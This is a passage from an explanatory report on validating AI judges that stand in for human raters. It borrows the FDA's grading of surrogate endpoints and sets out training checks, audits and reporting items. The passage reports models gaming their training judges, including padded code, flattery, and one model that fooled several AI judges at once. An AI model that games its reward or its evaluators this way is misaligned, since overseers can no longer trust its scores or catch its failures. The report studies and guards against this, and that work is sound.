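No experiment has compared all these approaches under the same conditions, so any explanation is tentative. The best-supported one is that the judge could observe what people care about. A judge that sees a recording of a website running gives a high score only if the buttons appear to work, while one that reads the code can give a higher score just because the code is longer. Chi and colleagues and the Qwen team each compared these two kinds of judge directly and found less padding with the recordings.

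Gentle optimization probably helped too. The Qwen team's human-tested gain came from choosing among four answers, which was still safely beneficial in the invented example. The failures mostly appeared in runs of hundreds of steps. It may also have helped that Arena's reward models were trained on votes from the same public that uses its site. A general-purpose model given only a written rubric has to predict people's preferences without such votes.

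The result also depends on the task. The procedure that lowered the medical score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raised the corresponding score for writing by 16 points, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Success with one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the procedure will work with another.

The successes also faced easier tests than the failures. Researchers found several of the failures only by using criteria they had held back or by reading the answers. Liu and colleagues' model would have counted as a success if they had tested it only on the benchmark.

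### Validating a judge during training

Some checks are possible before training starts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers edited 300 answers and measured how the reward changed. Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The support team can run the same test on old replies, removing the delivery date from some and adding unwanted policy text to others. If either edit raises the score or barely lowers it, the team should fix the judge before training.

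Once training begins, the team needs fresh human labels on the model's current answers at several stages, because old labels describe answers the model no longer gives. Most of the fall in the medical model's score came in the first sixth of its run, so the first check should come early. Customers can compare each saved version of the model with the starting version on 400 questions, which gives a margin of error of about five points. Flattery can win customers over, as it did the users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, so experienced agents should read some of the answers too.

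Between human checks, the team can use a second judge, from another developer, that plays no part in training. It is cheap enough to run on every saved version of the model. If its scores stop rising while the training judge's keep rising, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both keep rising, the team learns less, because the model may be fooling both judges, as Liu and colleagues' model fooled several at once. The second judge also loses its independence if the team repeatedly adjusts training to raise the scores it gives.

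These invented results show how the three measurements might develop. Each figure is a win rate against the starting model.

| Training step | Training judge | Second judge | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| 100 | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| 200 | 76% | 63% | 53% |
| 300 | 85% | 61% | 47% |

The team would continue training if it relied on the training judge, and stop at step 200 if it relied on the second judge. Customers liked the version from step 100 best. With 400 labels per version, the five-point drop by step 200 could be chance, but the 11-point drop by step 300 is larger than its margin of error of about seven points. If customers compared the versions from steps 100 and 200 directly, the margin on that difference would fall to about five points.

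The team should write down its stopping rule before training, while it has no results to defend. It might stop as soon as customers fail to prefer the current version to the best earlier one, or when the second judge's score falls twice in a row. If it stops on a false alarm, it loses only a little improvement. After stopping, the team goes back to the version that customers liked best and tests it on new questions, because the best of several results is partly due to luck.

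Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no labels. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. This gap narrows while the model is still learning the rubric's criteria. In four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak according to the three stronger judges. This makes the signal a useful cue to collect human labels early, but nobody has tested it against human verdicts.

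A team that wants to keep training past the stopping point can update the judge. The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that trains its reward model on the current model's own output, which reduces the mismatch between the two. Keeping a judge reliable over long training is still an unsolved problem. The support team could retrain its judge on the labels from its latest check, but it would then need new labels to validate the retrained judge, since a judge will do well on answers it has just learned from.

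## Deciding what a judge may be used for, and checking it afterwards

A judge may be good enough to choose which prompts people should look at without being able to replace them. Whoever approves a judge therefore has to say which decisions a team may base on it, and for which changes. Drug regulators do the same for surrogate endpoints.

### How regulators grade surrogates

The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* distinguishes three grades of surrogate. Researchers are still evaluating whether a candidate surrogate predicts any benefit to patients. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. A validated surrogate also has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval of a drug, while a reasonably likely surrogate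 can support only accelerated approval, which is provisional.

Each grade applies to a particular use. For each surrogate, the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the disease, the patients, the type of approval and the way the drug works. The amount of HIV in the blood supports ordinary approval of antiviral drugs. Clearing amyloid from the brain supports only accelerated approval, for antibodies given in early Alzheimer's disease. Blood pressure supports ordinary approval of any type of drug for hypertension, though Fleming and DeMets trusted it less in 1996.

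A company may use bone density, which misled doctors about fluoride, to show that a drug treats osteoporosis in men, but only after showing in postmenopausal women that the drug prevents spinal fractures. The FDA decides each case separately and warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting will suit another. If a surrogate supported an accelerated approval but later trials found no benefit, the agency stops accepting that surrogate for that use.

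### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA has granted accelerated approvals since 1992. According to FDA and NIH's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a drug qualifies only if it treats a serious, life-threatening disease and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if they don't.

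Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, is a recent failure. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA approved it in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in patients whose cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial assigned 724 such patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca plus the older drug irinotecan, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 on the combination and 10.7 on chemotherapy. *Zepzelca Fails to Meet Main Goal of Phase III Lagoon Trial* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026) reports that the death rate was 19 percent higher on Zepzelca alone than on chemotherapy, a difference that chance could explain.

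The FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it. The trial does not show that Zepzelca is useless, because the comparison group also received effective drugs. Patients on Zepzelca alone had fewer serious side effects (35 percent against 64 percent). But tumour shrinkage was not a good reason for doctors to expect longer survival than with the older drugs. Zepzelca remains approved as a maintenance treatment alongside another drug, because a separate trial supports that use.

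Most accelerated approvals for cancer drugs turn out better. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61 percent to full approval and withdrawn 19 percent, with 20 percent still undecided. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years, so patients got the successful drugs about three years earlier than they otherwise might have. In May 2026, before Zepzelca, the FDA's *Withdrawn* list had 31 entries, two of which, Opdivo and Keytruda, were also for previously treated small cell lung cancer.

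Confirmation of a drug's benefit often comes late, and doctors keep prescribing the drug in the meantime. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline. RAPS's *Study* describes research on three cancer drugs that later failed their confirmatory trials. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers received one of these drugs instead of standard care.

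Other follow-up studies run late too. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a safety study that the FDA required when it approved the drug Tavneos in 2021. Four years later, the company had enrolled 21 of the 300 planned patients. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused. A company that already sells its drug has little commercial reason to hurry a study that might end those sales. Companies tend to settle accelerated approvals sooner when they start the confirmatory trial before approval.

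### Three grades for a judge

The three grades below are a proposal that adapts the FDA's scheme to AI judges. They are not an established standard, and nobody has tested them as a scheme.

| Grade | Evidence required | Uses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening (compare a candidate surrogate) | A written definition of the human judgment; better-than-chance agreement on about 100 labelled pairs; consistent verdicts when the answers swap places; a test with planted errors | Choosing which ideas people should evaluate |
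| Provisional (compare a reasonably likely surrogate) | All of the above, plus several hundred human labels from recent changes of the same kind, with disagreements counted separately in each direction | Adopting a change that the team can easily undo, until people confirm or reverse it by a fixed date |
| Independent (compare a validated surrogate) | All of the above, plus a record of many past changes in a named class, with the judged and human effects of each; a stated limit on the risk; continuing audits | Adopting or rejecting clear cases in that class without asking people; uncertain cases still go to people |

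The requirements for the screening grade are low because people make the final decision. The main risk is that the team rejects a good prompt because the judge can't detect its advantage, just as a laboratory test would have led doctors to reject interferon gamma. The team can check for this by having customers compare a few randomly chosen rejected prompts with the current one. The team shouldn't cite the win rate the judge gave the winning prompt as evidence of what customers like.

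The provisional grade requires evidence that the judge is unlikely to be wrong about which option people prefer. Suppose 400 labels from recent edits show that the judge overestimates the new prompt's win rate by two points, with a margin of error of four and a half points. The overestimate could plausibly be as large as six or seven points, so a judged win rate of 60 percent is high enough to adopt an edit for now, but 54 percent isn't. People still have to confirm the decision because the error may be larger on the next edit.

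The record of accelerated approval suggests how to organise that confirmation. Before adopting the change, the team should order the human labels, write down what result would justify keeping it, and arrange for the old prompt to be restored automatically if the labels don't arrive in time. Customers can compare answers within a week, so a team has much less excuse than a drug company for being late. Each confirmed or reversed decision also adds a data point to the record needed for the independent grade.

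For the independent grade, the team should test the record as well as fit a line to it. Schultzberg suggests using the earlier changes to predict the human effects of later ones, then comparing the predictions with the actual effects. If the method works, actual effects plotted against predicted ones should scatter around a line with a slope of 1 that passes through zero. A slope of 0.5 would mean the differences between changes are half as large as predicted. He also suggests checking that the relationship is the same for each recognisable kind of change in the record.

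No grade covers training a model on the judge's verdicts. That use requires fresh human labels on the trained model's own answers. A judge can also have different grades for different changes, just as the drug Zepzelca kept one approved use and lost another.

### Whether a judge can replace people

The independent grade takes people out of some decisions, and researchers disagree about whether that is ever justified. The dispute is sharpest in information retrieval, where researchers compare search engines using labels that record which documents are relevant to a query. Some, including Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, argue that a model's judgments cannot replace human ones as the final reference. Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues accept a judge in place of human raters once it has passed their tests, and Schultzberg accepts decisions without people when a class of changes has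 a good enough record.

The argument against replacing human judgments is that a final reference must be able to show that a judge is wrong, and a judge's own verdicts can't do that. If they are the reference, a system that imitates the judge will score highly whatever people think of it. Liu and colleagues showed the danger with a model that fooled several AI judges, as did Dorner and colleagues with an exam in which GPT-4's answer key ranked the most improved system below the original. A judge can pass every test on current systems and still fail in these ways on future ones.

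The argument for replacing human raters with an AI judge depends on how good the human labels are. Because people often disagree, one person's label is only a rough guide to what people generally prefer. If a judge predicts other people's verdicts as well as an additional rater would, using the rater instead adds expense and delay but little information. This holds only if the judge does as well on the next systems it evaluates as on the ones in the test.

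That assumption is weakest for a public benchmark, which researchers may use for years to compare systems that don't exist yet. Clarke and Dietz's position is convincing there, but less so when a team has tested 200 wording edits on customers and makes another similar one. Even then, only people can show that the old record no longer applies, so the team must still ask them about some edits, though not every one.

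Meta's researchers were cautious with the AI judge they used for Dear Algo, a feature of the social network Threads that lets users ask for more or less of a topic (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Dear Algo*). They had people label 300 pairs of requests and posts without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the judge called a post relevant, people agreed 94.4 percent of the time (interval 88.8 to 98.9 percent). In another experiment, the researchers used the judge's numerical scores, which the human check had not covered. They called posts that scored at least 0.8 "judge-qualified" and did not claim that people would find them relevant. They see the known biases of AI judges as a reason to validate each judge in its own domain rather than replace people entirely.

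### The support team's decision

Suppose the support team has spent two years making provisional decisions and now has a record of 200 edits to its prompt. For each edit, the judge compared 1,000 pairs of answers, and customers labelled 400 pairs of answers to different questions. After correction for noise, the cross-change R² is 0.6, and the results of the latest 40 edits were close to what the team would have predicted from the first 160.

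Before analysing the record, the team wrote down which changes belong to the class:

- The edit changes only the wording, order or tone of the instructions.
- The assistant runs on the same base model and gains no new powers, such as issuing refunds.
- The customers write in English or Portuguese about deliveries or complaints.
- The average length of the replies changes by less than a third, as it did throughout the record.

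Prompt edits that meet this definition qualify for the independent grade. With the effects and the 10 percent risk limit assumed earlier, the team would use the judge's verdict alone to adopt about 16 of every 100 edits and reject 7. Customers would decide the other 77.

A change of base model does not qualify. The team has changed models only five times, which is far too few to estimate a relationship. A new model also changes the vocabulary, length and typical mistakes of the replies, and it may come from the judge's own developer. The judge is then more likely to treat old and new replies differently, which can make an improvement look like a loss. Schultzberg suggests that switching models may introduce such a bias where small prompt edits do not. His figures for both kinds of change come from a simulation, so the team should treat the distinction as a precaution rather than a measured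 fact.

The judge can still help the team choose a new model by narrowing six candidates to two. Customers then compare each finalist with the current model. Prediction-powered inference can combine the customers' labels with the judge's verdicts on the same answers, so the team needs somewhat fewer labels.

The team randomly selects half of the edits it adopts without consulting customers for audit. If it makes 100 edits a year, it audits 8 of the 16 it adopts this way, so the judge saves 16 + 7 − 8 = 15 human comparisons a year. This is a modest saving for two years of record-keeping. The team also gains time, because the 16 edits reach customers immediately and the audits follow later. If saving 15 comparisons and a few weeks' wait matters little to the team, the provisional grade is enough.

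### Why adopted changes need audits

While customers gave verdicts on every edit, the team could compare the judged effect with the human effect across the whole range. Once the team starts adopting edits with high judged win rates without asking customers, customers see only the uncertain cases, and the team has no human verdicts on the edits for which it relies entirely on the judge.

Schultzberg proves that monitoring only the uncertain cases in the middle isn't enough, because their results are compatible with any share of bad adoptions above the threshold, from none to all. Suppose an engineer notices that the judge tends to pick replies that begin by restating the customer's problem, and writes several edits that encourage this. The edits' judged win rates rise above 60 percent, but customers find the replies tiresome. The team adopts all of these edits without asking customers, and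 the results for other edits look the same as before.

The rule can also weaken without anyone exploiting the judge. If the team stops revising a prompt as soon as it passes the threshold, most adopted edits will be close to the threshold, where the risk is highest.

Schultzberg simulated a team that evaluated 150 changes in each period and accepted a 10 percent risk. From the seventh period on, very large gains on the judge's score lowered the true outcome. Without audits, the team kept adopting about 19 changes per period, and 31 percent of them did no good. A statistical monitor on the changes that still went to user tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. When the team audited 40 percent of its adopted changes, the same kind of monitor detected it in 96 percent of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. Harmful adoptions after the seventh period fell from 59 to 23 per run.

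The support team will learn more slowly than the simulated team, because it carries out about eight audits a year and the simulated team carried out that many per period. From its record, the support team predicts that adopted edits gain an average of 3.8 points with customers. With 400 labels on each of eight audited edits, it can measure that average to within about 2.4 points. A year's audits would give it a nearly nine in ten chance of detecting a fall in the true average to zero, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall by half.

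The audited edits have to be a random sample. If a team audits the edits it feels uneasy about, the average will usually be lower than the true one, and the team won't be able to tell whether the judge has become worse. It can investigate those edits too, but should keep their results out of the average. It should also occasionally audit a rejected edit, since customers might have liked it.

The team could instead spread the same 3,200 preference labels over all 16 adopted edits, with 200 labels each. This would measure the average effect slightly more precisely, but each edit's own effect only to within seven points instead of five. Auditing fewer edits with more labels each makes it easier to decide which ones to reverse.

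### What ends a validation

A validation covers one judge, one class of change and one group of people. Wang and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the text-generation settings and the threshold, so changing any of these produces a different judge. Even a newer model from the same developer needs its own test, since Han and Kim's three Claude judges did not match voters equally well.

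| What changes | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, version, prompt or threshold | Rescore the stored answers and repeat the analysis with the existing human labels |
| The class of change, for example a new base model or the power to issue refunds | Let people decide until a new record exists |
| The population, for example customers in a new country | Collect new labels from those customers and test the judge on them |
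| The audit results fall clearly below the prediction | Return to provisional decisions and look for the cause |

Replacing the judge is the easiest of these to deal with, because customers' verdicts on old answers don't depend on which model was judging. Since the support team stored the answer pairs, it can have a new judge compare all 200,000 without asking any customers.

A new base model needs human approval itself, and it also ends the validation for later prompt edits, because all 200 edits in the record were made on the old model. The team should return to the provisional grade and check whether the first few dozen edits on the new model follow the old relationship.

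Some changes happen without the team's knowledge. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the team should have the judge compare the same 500 pairs every month. If about 6 percent of verdicts normally differ from one month to the next because the model's output varies, a jump to 15 percent would suggest that the judge has changed. Only new human labels, however, will show whether what customers want has changed. A fixed expiry date, perhaps a year away, ensures that somebody reviews the evidence even if no one has noticed a change.

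### What to report

Readers of an evaluation need to know that an AI judge replaced people and why the team thought that was acceptable. Medical researchers have often left out the equivalent information when they used a surrogate outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006. Only 37 of the 109 trials that used a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid.

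Their checklist has eleven items for trial reports. A companion paper, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), has nine for the plans researchers write before a trial. Nearly 200 people from 30 countries, including patients, statisticians and regulators, rated the draft items. Both checklists cover what to report, but researchers choose the method of validation.

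The table adapts the CONSORT-Surrogate items to AI judges, combining the abstract and introduction items into one. The last column shows what the support team might write about an edit with a judged win rate of 58 percent.

| Item for a trial | Item for an AI judge | The support team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the main outcome is a surrogate, and for what | Say at the start that an AI judge gave the verdicts, and whose verdicts they replace | An AI judge replaced recent customers, who would have said which answer they would rather have received |
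| Give the reason for using a surrogate | Explain why people did not judge the answers | Customer comparisons take a week per edit |
| Give the evidence of validity, and say whether it applies to this setting | Name the judge's version and the tests it passed, for which changes and people, or say that there were none | 200 wording edits on the current base model, with customers writing in English or Portuguese |
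| Say whether the sample size reflects the smallest effect that predicts a benefit | Give the smallest judged effect that predicts a human benefit, and the number of pairs | A judged win rate of 56.3 percent at a 10 percent risk; 1,000 pairs |
| Report every part of a combined outcome | Report human and AI verdicts separately if a score combines them | AI verdicts only |
| Interpret the result in light of the surrogate's validity and the balance of benefit and risk | Give the expected human effect beside the judged one, and weigh it against possible harm | Judged 58 percent; expected human win rate 53.5 percent; easy to reverse |
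| Say whether the trial could detect harms | Name the serious errors that the judge or the sample could miss | Wrong refund steps, and any error rarer than one reply in 1,000 |
| Describe plans to verify the result on the true outcome | Say when people will check the change, and what would reverse it | Entered in the audit lottery; the team reverses it if customers clearly prefer the old answers |
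| Say whether participants knew about the surrogate | Say whether the person approving the change knew that no people had compared the answers | The product manager knew |
| Describe access to data on both outcomes | Say where others can find human and AI verdicts on the same answers | Stored internally for the next validation |

The team should fill in as much as it can before the judge gives verdicts, so that it can't choose the threshold or the class of change to suit the result. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers to consider measuring the true outcome in every surrogate trial, even when the trial is too small to give a conclusive result. Fifty human labels on each edit would similarly provide little evidence about that edit, but over 100 edits they would add up to 5,000 labels for the next validation.

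The item on harms needs particular care because a win rate barely reflects rare, disastrous replies. If one reply in 5,000 tells a customer to send their card number to a stranger, a test of 1,000 questions will produce no such reply about four times in five. Each one that does appear changes the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The team therefore needs a separate search for dangerous replies, with its own test questions, however well the judge predicts what customers prefer.
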